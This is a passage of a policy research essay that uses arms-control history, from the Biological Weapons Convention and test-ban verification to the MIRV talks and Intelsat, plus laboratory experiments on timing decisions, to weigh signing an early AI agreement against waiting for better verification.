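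The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both from the final text, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate.

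The Soviet Union was already preparing to break the convention. At the end of 1971 its leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme, which came to include 40 to 50 research and production facilities. Some of the factories could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision to several causes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering and found that Soviet leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. The armed forces tended to copy any new American technology. Many officials also doubted that the United States had ended its own programme. A Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was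 superficial. Leitenberg reports that the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued, and did not stop until mid-1971. No available Soviet document shows whether the deception affected the decision.

Inspections could have let the United States prove that it had stopped, but they would not have removed the other motives. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion before signing the convention, so the convention did not cause it, but it did increase the need for secrecy. Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal.

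An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made the US government suspicious, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times to shut it down. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and Russia promised access to its military laboratories. Talks about that access failed between 1993 and 1996, and Leitenberg notes that the three main military sites have stayed closed to outsiders.

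The discovery damaged trust in Moscow, but it also helped persuade other governments to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Ward (2004) says the revelations about Iraq's programme and the new Chemical Weapons Convention contributed too. Experts studied 21 possible verification measures and reported favourably in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995.

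The BWC protocol talks ended on 25 July 2001, when the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no changes could make it acceptable. According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, he thought inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty site, but could expose commercial secrets and defensive research at innocent ones. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote his more general claim that the traditional approach to verification "is not a workable structure for biological weapons". An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that no other country opposed the draft. Most delegations still saw no point in continuing without the United States.

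People who followed the talks still disagree about whether this was a missed opportunity. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the United States and some others backed away just as an effective system began to take shape. Ward replies that the 1994 mandate was flawed from the start, and that the United States would eventually have had to abandon the talks or accept a harmful text. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton would have embraced the protocol. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, thought Clinton would probably have rejected it.

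Part of the dispute concerns how good verification has to be. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States wanted at least a 50% chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it. A government that cares mainly about deterrence can accept weaker inspections than one that wants to be confident of finding a violation, provided that the consequences of being caught are severe enough. The Soviet programme suggests that they were mild, since the convention imposed no automatic penalty and no party left it in response.

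Governments returned to verification only in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. By the end of August 2026, negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the group's text (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). They had five working days left, at a United Nations session scheduled for 7 to 11 December (*Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because the paragraphs on verification cover what future discussions might address.

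### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted something to sign at their summit in July 1974, and a broader arms agreement was not ready. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that negotiators wrote the text in five weeks.

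Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up much by signing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Newer missiles carried several smaller warheads, which reduced the need for very large tests, as the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) explains in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*. The treaty's limit on the size of tests also took effect only in 1976. Until then, the United States tested new weapons at two to seven times the limit, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

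Each government planned to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves that reached stations abroad. Seismologists measure the magnitude M of the waves and then work out the yield q from the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The Americans had derived A and B from explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a blast's seismic energy, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore looks larger than it is unless the estimate is corrected for this difference. The Nevada formula had already overestimated a 1965 American test in Alaska, giving 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

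Even with the right correction, some random error would remain. American estimates at the time were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The table shows what this implies if errors are independent from one test to the next.

| True yield (kilotons) | Chance that one test appears legal | Chance that five tests all appear legal |
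|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 3% |
| 200 | 21% | 0.04% |
| 300 | 2.5% | About 1 in 100 million |

A government that often tested well above the limit would soon be caught, but one that tested exactly at the limit would also appear to break it about half the time. Gan's model leaves out these false alarms, which caused most of the trouble with this treaty.

The negotiators had foreseen the problem, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed that each side would give the other geological data and the yields of past tests to calibrate its instruments, but only on ratification. Some senators would not approve the treaty because the United States could not measure Soviet tests well enough, and without ratification the Soviet Union did not hand over the data that would have improved the measurements.

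In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring agency agreed that yield estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet yields. Because the formula is logarithmic, half a correction leaves a large error. If the full correction would have halved every estimate, for example, half of it would have made a legal 150-kiloton test look like 212 kilotons. During the 1980s, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation, in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), came to see the treaty as a symbol of signing before securing verification.

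The accusations were probably wrong. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed them on a failure to account for the geology. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when analysts used the same methods. The overall pattern was consistent with the Soviet Union observing the limit.

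Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev began to repair the treaty after 1986. Reagan wanted inspectors to use CORRTEX, a method in which they lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. In August 1988 Soviet scientists monitored an explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans monitored one in Kazakhstan. Both governments were satisfied, although the American equipment reportedly put the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently a violation of the treaty by the standards of the earlier accusations.

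New protocols followed in June 1990, allowing on-site inspections of tests above 35 kilotons and close-range measurements of tests above 50. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), concluded that these measures and American intelligence were together good enough to monitor Soviet compliance. To hide a 300-kiloton test, for instance, the Soviet Union would now have to muffle it until it looked like 35 kilotons, which would take years and an underground cavity costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee also ruled out any major past Soviet violation. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it entered into force in December.

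Better tools did repair this agreement, but the lack of them was not the main problem. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic methods to match CORRTEX if the Soviet site were calibrated, and the data exchange of 1974 would have started that calibration. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the delay was political. Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban instead, while the Reagan administration opposed a complete ban and used the argument over measurement to delay one. Paine worked for an organisation that campaigned for a test ban, but a former Reagan defence official described the same strategy in 1988. The Soviet position changed under Gorbachev, who was willing to accept foreign inspectors.

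The repair also came late. The two countries carried out almost 500 nuclear explosions between 1976 and ratification. After the treaty entered into force, Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. American inspectors never used their new rights, because the Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October 1990.

### Intelsat

In 1961 the United States set out to build a global satellite communications system. It led the world in the technology but wanted foreign partners, partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it created Intelsat by signing interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes these agreements as a possible model for governing AI.

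Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would dilute this share, but it could not fall below 50.5%. Comsat, an American company, managed the system. Important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

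In return, the interim agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent ones. The governing committee first had to report on the alternatives, which it did in December 1968. The talks opened in February 1969 and went slowly until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970. Members settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used. They also moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979 and created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

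The American government had expected to lose control of Intelsat and accepted this because the first years mattered most to it. It wanted a quick success in the space race, and it wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built a system that served only rich countries or new transatlantic cables took away the business. Early control also let it choose satellites in high, fixed orbits, which could serve developing countries with cheaper ground stations. By 1969 Intelsat covered the whole world, and the most important technical decisions had been made.

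All sides also expected the American lead to shrink. European governments had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so they preferred to settle the permanent terms later, when they would be stronger. The United States tried to make the interim period as long as possible for the same reason. The Americans got early control in exchange for giving the Europeans a say later, and each side got what it valued more. The United States also needed other countries to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, which gave it a reason to keep its promise.

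This is the smoothest revision of the four, but the least like an arms agreement. The members were mostly allies, and none of them could hide a satellite network or gain much by secretly breaking the rules. In 1964 they could not foresee how traffic and technology would develop, but several years of operation showed them. If the American lead had been growing, the United States would have given up more by promising to renegotiate, and the others would have found the promise harder to believe. Forethought makes the same point about AI, where American dominance might increase.

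### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon or any other part of outer space as national territory, but lets every state explore and use space freely. It does not specify whether a company that extracts ice or metal from the Moon owns it. Some governments read the ban on national claims as covering resources. Others compare the Moon to the high seas, which no country owns but where a fishing crew may keep its catch.

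The gap did little harm for decades because nobody could mine in space. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the rocks they brought back from the Moon, and other states did not seriously object. Judging from investment treaties, governments seem to revise agreements mainly after they have been in disputes themselves, and there were almost no disputes over this gap. A state that reopened the treaty would also have put at risk parts it valued, including the ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

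Governments tried to fill the gap with a second treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to set up an international system to govern their exploitation when that is about to become feasible. An early AI agreement might similarly require new talks once verification improves. But fewer than 20 states have joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China have not. Countries that could reach the Moon had little reason to share control of its resources with the rest.

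The United States later acted without a new treaty, passing a law in 2015 that gave companies rights to the resources they extract. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon, which affirm that extracting resources is not in itself a national claim. More than 50 countries have now signed. A group of willing states can therefore settle on one reading of a vague treaty much faster than all its parties can amend it. This approach is limited, however, because the leading rivals, Russia and China, have not signed the accords or accepted that reading.

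All the major space powers are still negotiating in a UN committee that decides by consensus. It has more than 100 members, according to *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* (Jenet, Schuman and colleagues, 2026). The first draft principles on space resources appeared in March 2025. States broadly agreed that year that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national claims still applies, according to the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025). The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026) reports that the working group planned up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September 2026. The principles will come almost 60 years after the treaty and will only be recommendations.

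### What made revision happen

| Agreement | Duty to renegotiate | Main revision | Years from signing until revised terms took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat (1964) | Yes, with a report and a conference | New voting shares and management | 9 |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | None | None | None after 59 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Review conferences only | None that is binding | None after 54 |
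| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | To keep seeking a complete ban, with no date | On-site inspection and measurement | 16 |

The agreement that members revised fastest was the only one with a firm procedure for replacing its terms. That fits Koremenos's findings on planned renegotiation, though governments may accept such a procedure only when they already expect to agree. Duties to negotiate that set no date achieved less. The Biological Weapons Convention committed its parties to negotiate a chemical weapons ban in good faith, but *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019) notes that it took them another 22 years to get one.

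Formal power to amend a treaty made little difference. A majority of the parties can adopt an amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention or the Outer Space Treaty, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it. An amendment providing for inspections would be of limited use if Russia or the United States did not accept it. The Moon Agreement had the same weakness. In each case, revision depended on the few governments whose conduct mattered most, and any one of them could prevent it by staying out.

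Disputes helped put revision on the agenda. Accusations about Soviet nuclear tests led to the protocols of 1990, and the discovery of the Soviet biological weapons programme led to the verification talks of the 1990s. Only the first effort succeeded, because by then both governments wanted a verified limit on large tests, or at least preferred it to the alternatives. The United States did not want the biological weapons protocol in 2001, and better technology might not have changed its mind, since it objected partly to exposing its own secrets.

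In the worked example, therefore, tools could arrive without the parties being willing to use them, and the chance of renegotiation must account for that willingness. Nothing in these histories supports a figure above the 10% to 80% range drawn from the statistics. The test ban is already in those statistics, so it should not be counted again.

None of these agreements collapsed over cheating, even after one party had secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade. The worked example, by contrast, assumed a 20% chance of collapse. Without that risk, signing early would be worth 58.0 and waiting 53.2. But these figures count a weak agreement at full value even if a rival is secretly ignoring it. If hidden cheating halves the value of a weak agreement, whether it is signed early or late, signing early is worth 44.0 and waiting 47.6.

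Poor verification damaged trust in opposite ways. It let the Soviet Union hide a vast programme that violated a convention most governments thought it was observing, and it made the Soviet Union appear to break a test limit that it was probably respecting. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might both miss a secret data centre and mistake permitted work at a declared one for a forbidden training run.

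### Whether a better agreement was available

A defender of early signing can argue that acting early caused none of these flaws, because the parties could not have obtained better terms at the time. The Biological Weapons Convention supports this argument. The Soviet Union had resisted on-site inspections in the test ban talks of the early 1960s, and it joined the convention only after the other negotiators stopped asking for them. Holding out for inspections would probably have delayed the treaty until Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The United States also gave up little by signing, since it had already abandoned its biological weapons programme.

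It is harder to tell whether signing in 1972 made a verified ban less likely later. Chemical weapons offer a comparison, because negotiators separated them from biological weapons and kept working on a chemical treaty. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for routine inspections, in 1993. Perhaps having a biological treaty reduced the pressure to write a better one. But a ban on chemical weapons is also easier to verify, because an army needs large quantities of them, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample. That difference probably explains more of the gap between the two treaties. Waiting had a downside too, since Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in the 1980s, while negotiations were still under way.

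The test ban fits the defence less well. American officials first considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons, and van der Vink and Paine report that foreign seismic stations could have monitored these just as readily. The Soviet Union was calling for a complete ban, but the limit rose to 150 kilotons because the US defence secretary insisted on it. The negotiators could also have exchanged calibration data at signature instead of at ratification, which might have prevented much of the later dispute. The parties could have made both improvements in 1974, so the case supports designing early agreements more carefully and gives little support to waiting.

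Intelsat's European members could not have won better terms in 1964 without a satellite system of their own. Signing gave them access to the technology and a guaranteed chance to renegotiate, so they gave up very little.

States probably could not have agreed on space resources in 1967, since the Moon Agreement failed to attract the major space powers even 12 years later. If they had waited to sign a treaty, they might have lost the ban on national claims. States accepted the ban before anyone had landed on the Moon, and a country that had just planted its flag there might have been less willing to rule out owning territory.

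## Case histories of waiting for better verification

American and Soviet leaders waited to limit long-range nuclear missiles until they could verify an agreement. They argued about inspection through the 1950s and agreed on limits only in 1972, when each side could count the other's missiles from space. But during the wait, the United States finished testing a new kind of missile whose warheads satellites could not count.

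### Counting missiles from orbit

In the 1950s the United States would not limit its weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union regarded most inspection as spying. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would photograph the other from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused. His country had fewer long-range weapons than it wanted others to believe, so it had more reason to keep them secret. A conference in Geneva on preventing surprise attacks ended without agreement in December 1958.

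Satellites avoided the dispute because they didn't need the other side's permission. The American CORONA programme flew its first successful mission in August 1960. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how CORONA photographed large areas and found the sites, while a second type of satellite, GAMBIT, took close-up pictures of a few of them from 1963. By 1968 American analysts could state flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA would have photographed any new ones. The Soviet Union protested against spy satellites at first, but stopped once it had its own.

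The 1972 accords, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, relied on these satellites. One accord limited defences against ballistic missiles. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a lasting treaty. Each side would check the other's compliance using "national technical means", a euphemism for satellites and other intelligence equipment, and each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment.

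This case supports waiting better than any other. An arms limit in 1955 would have depended on trust or on inspectors whom the Soviet Union would not admit. By 1972, counting launchers required neither.

However, the satellites were ready years before Soviet leaders, who wanted to catch up with the United States before negotiating. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, recounts that the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964 because it was behind and a freeze would have kept it there. When President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson brought up strategic arms.

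The two governments therefore probably did not miss a chance to agree on launchers before the late 1960s, but the delay still led to a higher limit on Soviet launchers. In late 1966 the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1968, against 1,054 American ones. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep 1,618, according to the US Department of Defense's official history. A freeze at the level the Pentagon expected would have held the Soviet force to about a third of that.

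### Missiles with several warheads

SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads. This mattered because of the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. In 1969, American officials predicted that 400 large Soviet missiles could eventually carry 3,200 accurate warheads, about three for each of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles that formed most of the American land-based force. When both sides have accurate MIRVs, whichever fires first can destroy several enemy missiles with each of its own, so each side has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

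A ban on MIRVs was much easier to verify before they worked than afterwards. A new system needs many test flights, which satellites and radar can observe. Once in service, a missile with three warheads looks the same from outside as a missile with one, so a ban without inspectors could rely only on stopping the tests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1965 | President Johnson authorises the American MIRV programme |
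| August 1968 | The United States makes its first test flight, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia prevents the start of arms talks that autumn |
| June 1969 | The United States has made seven test flights of MIRVed Minuteman missiles and plans 21 more within a year |
| November 1969 | Exploratory arms talks open in Helsinki |
| Summer 1970 | The United States completes its tests and has its first MIRVed missiles in silos |
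| Summer 1973 | The Soviet Union begins testing |
| 1974 | The Soviet Union begins deployment |

Several people tried to stop the tests in time. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged President Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, warned that it would limit the president's options. That June, Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American negotiators, proposed a plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. Smith argued that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The military chiefs replied that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary, and Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. Neither side raised the subject in Helsinki.

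Congress kept up the pressure, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 to call for a halt to new strategic deployments. In April 1970 both governments finally made proposals on MIRVs.

| Proposal | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each proposal suited the country that made it. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so its terms would have let it stockpile MIRVs legally while preventing the Soviet Union from developing them. The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing and given the United States no way to check factories.

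Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Moscow, and that they included inspections because they knew the Soviet Union would refuse them. The arms control scholar Michael Krepon writes in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the Americans also wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and have early-warning radars dismantled. The argument over measuring nuclear tests later served a similar purpose for American officials who opposed a complete test ban. A government that says it is waiting for better verification may not want the agreement at all.

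### Whether a MIRV ban was possible

A ban would have failed if tests were easy to hide. Kissinger's scientific advisers and a presidential advisory committee under the former diplomat John McCloy thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. Officials at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran America's spy satellites, were less sure. The satellites sent film back to Earth in capsules, and the next model, HEXAGON, would carry four. A rule against releasing several objects from space might therefore have outlawed the satellites that both sides needed for verification. Colonel Lew Allen of that office reported in October 1969 that he could find no feature that separated film capsules from warheads clearly enough for a precise ban.

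Allen's objection applies better to a single flight than to a whole test programme. The Americans planned 28 Minuteman flights by mid-1970. If the Soviet Union needed as many, and analysts had only an independent one-in-ten chance of recognising each, the analysts would have had about a 95% chance of recognising at least one. A colleague of Allen's worried that a ban would restrain only the United States, because Congress would never pay for secret tests.

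It is harder to know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to stop testing. Stopping would have been a sacrifice, because the United States had already tested a MIRV and the Soviet Union had not. The delegation asked for permission to add a production ban, which would have removed the most obvious unfairness in the American offer, but Washington refused.

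Kissinger thought the Soviet leaders were not ready, and some evidence supports him. They had rejected the 1964 freeze when they were behind, and their own proposal in 1970 exempted tests. Time magazine had predicted during the 1969 debate that they would stall until they caught up. A few officials' recollections are not enough to establish what the Soviet leadership would have decided. An offer might have shown this, and Washington had little to lose by making one. The claim of a missed window is therefore plausible but unproven. If there was one, the United States missed it mainly by choice. Better verification technology would not have changed that choice.

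In June 1970 McCloy told Nixon he doubted that the two sides could negotiate a ban on MIRVs later if they left it out of the main package. Kissinger wrote to Nixon that July that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs. But he also saw American MIRVs as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 new missiles that the Soviet Union was deploying each year.

The American advantage did not last. By Kieninger's account, the Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. In 1973 Kissinger asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own MIRVs. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two sides agreed to a limit of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each. A few days later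 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs.

### The START II ban

Inspectors turned out to be the way to count the warheads inside a missile. The 1991 START treaty let each side visit the other's bases and check how many warheads a selected missile carried. In January 1993, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on all land-based intercontinental missiles.

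START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads never took effect. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996, but the Russian parliament approved it only in 2000, on condition that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences remained in force. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and Russia said the next day that it was no longer bound by START II. The United States later reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each anyway, while Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its own.

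START II came 23 years after the 1970 proposals, and by then a ban on MIRVs meant removing weapons that both countries had built their forces around. Russia had more to give up because it kept a larger share of its warheads on land. Verification was no longer the obstacle, but the treaty failed because of a dispute about missile defence, which Smith's 1969 plan would have banned along with MIRVs.

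### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The United States argued early on that treaty negotiations were premature because states did not yet understand the technology or agree on what to regulate. A definition written too soon could cover systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react, or rule out weapons that might hit fewer civilians than a soldier would. It could also miss the weapons that later prove most dangerous.

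Opponents of new rules also argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel hold this position. The Red Cross disagrees, saying that existing law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. A better definition would not persuade a government to sign if it thinks current law is enough, so this argument would not weaken with time.

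Armed forces have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI assistance in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, also points to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Using these weapons in war may clarify what a treaty should cover, but armies will not want to give up weapons they already have.

The parties were still far apart at the review conference of November 2026. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus.

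Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives a detailed account of how the text changed during the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The majority first gave up the promise of a binding protocol, and by 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "negotiate" had been replaced by "elaborate", the word the conference adopted.

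The leading military powers would probably not have accepted binding rules on autonomous weapons earlier either. Russia resisted them well before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The missed opportunity, if there was one, was a treaty among willing states. Governments that wanted to ban landmines left the same forum in the 1990s and signed their own treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might have set a norm before the weapons spread, but it would not have bound the countries most likely to build them.

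In 1995 the convention's members banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. But they have passed no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Few armies depended on blinding lasers, whereas autonomous weapons could give armies an advantage in almost every kind of combat.

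Verification would be difficult even if the major powers agreed. A drone that needs a person to approve each strike can look the same as one that does not, and a software update may turn one into the other. No way to tell them apart has emerged since 2014. The final dispute in Geneva was about the wording and legal force of a text.

### Building the tool during the talks

Negotiators in the 1950s benefited from spy satellites that were being developed for other purposes. The United States needed CORONA to find Soviet targets and would have built it even if nobody had wanted an arms treaty. By 1969, arms control had itself become a reason to keep funding satellites. That spring, the Nixon administration cancelled the HEXAGON satellite program to save money. It restored the program after intelligence officials showed that the American proposals for the arms talks assumed HEXAGON's photographs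 would be available, and cancelled a crewed space observatory instead. Budget officials tried to cancel HEXAGON again in November, when the talks had just begun, but failed.

The National Reconnaissance Office also worked out what different treaties would cost to monitor. The most demanding would have required six HEXAGON and six GAMBIT missions a year instead of four of each, at an extra cost of $144 million on average. The office also had to correct negotiators who overestimated what satellites could do. The negotiators in turn made the satellites more useful in a way engineers could not, because the accords barred both sides from deliberately hiding their weapons from them.

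In the worked example, raising the chance of getting the tool by ten percentage points raises the value of waiting from 53.2 to 57.4. If talks during the wait did that and also cut the chance of the window closing from 30% to 20%, waiting would be worth 65.6. These gains are invented, but the HEXAGON episode makes it believable that talks could raise the chance of getting the tool. Governments that want to monitor AI chips may need that help more than the missile negotiators did because, unlike a satellite, a monitor inside a rival's data centre needs the rival's consent.

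The MIRV case is a warning about the second kind of gain. The United States completed its tests and began deployment during the two and a half years of arms talks. The talks preserved the chance to limit launchers but not warheads, because neither side agreed to stop testing in the meantime. Brooke's moratorium would have preserved the chance to limit warheads too, and set the United States back only modestly. The first American test came about five years before the first Soviet one, so the United States could have paused for a year and still been well ahead if the talks failed. Kissinger's fear that a president would find it hard to resume testing was reasonable, but it must be weighed against a loss that 23 years of further diplomacy did not repair.

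These cases are too few and too different to estimate how likely an opportunity is to close while governments wait. The opportunity to limit launchers survived more than a decade of waiting, while the opportunity to verify a MIRV ban by watching tests lasted about two years from the first flight. The difference came from a technical step that ended easy verification. For AI, the comparable step would be training a system that is dangerous merely to run, which Scher and colleagues warned about. Governments that wait could agree not to take that step while they talk, but they would need some way to check even that promise.

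## Laboratory experiments on timing and broken trust

Experimenters can give volunteers similar decisions and change one condition at a time, which historians cannot do with the MIRV talks. The volunteers are paid according to what they decide. These experiments cover two ways the choice between signing and waiting can go wrong: people can act at the wrong time, or lose trust when an agreement fails.

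### Waiting without rivals

In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) tested whether people can time an irreversible investment. The value of an opportunity rose and fell at random, with an upward trend, and the opportunity could vanish at any moment. A participant who invested before it vanished received its current value minus a fixed cost. The best policy is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a margin that depends on how fast the value grows, how much it fluctuates and how likely the opportunity is to vanish.

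An earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports that 69 people played 80 rounds each. They invested at close to the right value when the best margin was small. When it was larger, they invested too early, though they came near the optimum in the last 20 rounds. They also reacted too little to differences in the risk that the opportunity would vanish, which corresponds to the risk of losing the chance to agree on AI.

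Governments will not get 60 practice rounds, so the early mistakes are more relevant to them than the later success. But people can also wait too long. In *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019), participants could choose at once or first gather more information. They gathered too little when information was cheap and too much when it was expensive, and lost between 10% and 25% of their potential earnings. If the chance to reach an agreement shrinks while governments wait for better verification, waiting is like gathering expensive information, and the result suggests that they might wait too long.

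Professionals make similar choices. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, List and Haigh (2010) compared 279 decisions by students with 252 by traders at the Chicago Board of Trade. One contract cost 10 units, paid 3 immediately and later paid either 12 or 1 with equal probability. A participant could buy it at once or give up the 3 units and decide after learning the later payment. Buying at once loses 0.5 on average, while waiting gains 1.

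In general, buying at once is better only if

X + (1 − p)(L − C) > 0,

where X is the immediate payment, C the cost, L the bad outcome and p the probability of the good one. The size of the good outcome does not appear, because someone who waits will buy anyway if the news is good. By the same logic, how well an early agreement might turn out is no reason to sign it now. What matters is how badly it might turn out and what it provides in the meantime. The rule assumes, however, that the opportunity will still be there later.

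Participants followed it fairly closely. Only 21% and 19% of students bought at once on two contracts for which buying at once was profitable but waiting was better. Traders responded to changes in the bad outcome but ignored changes in the good one.

### Waiting with rivals

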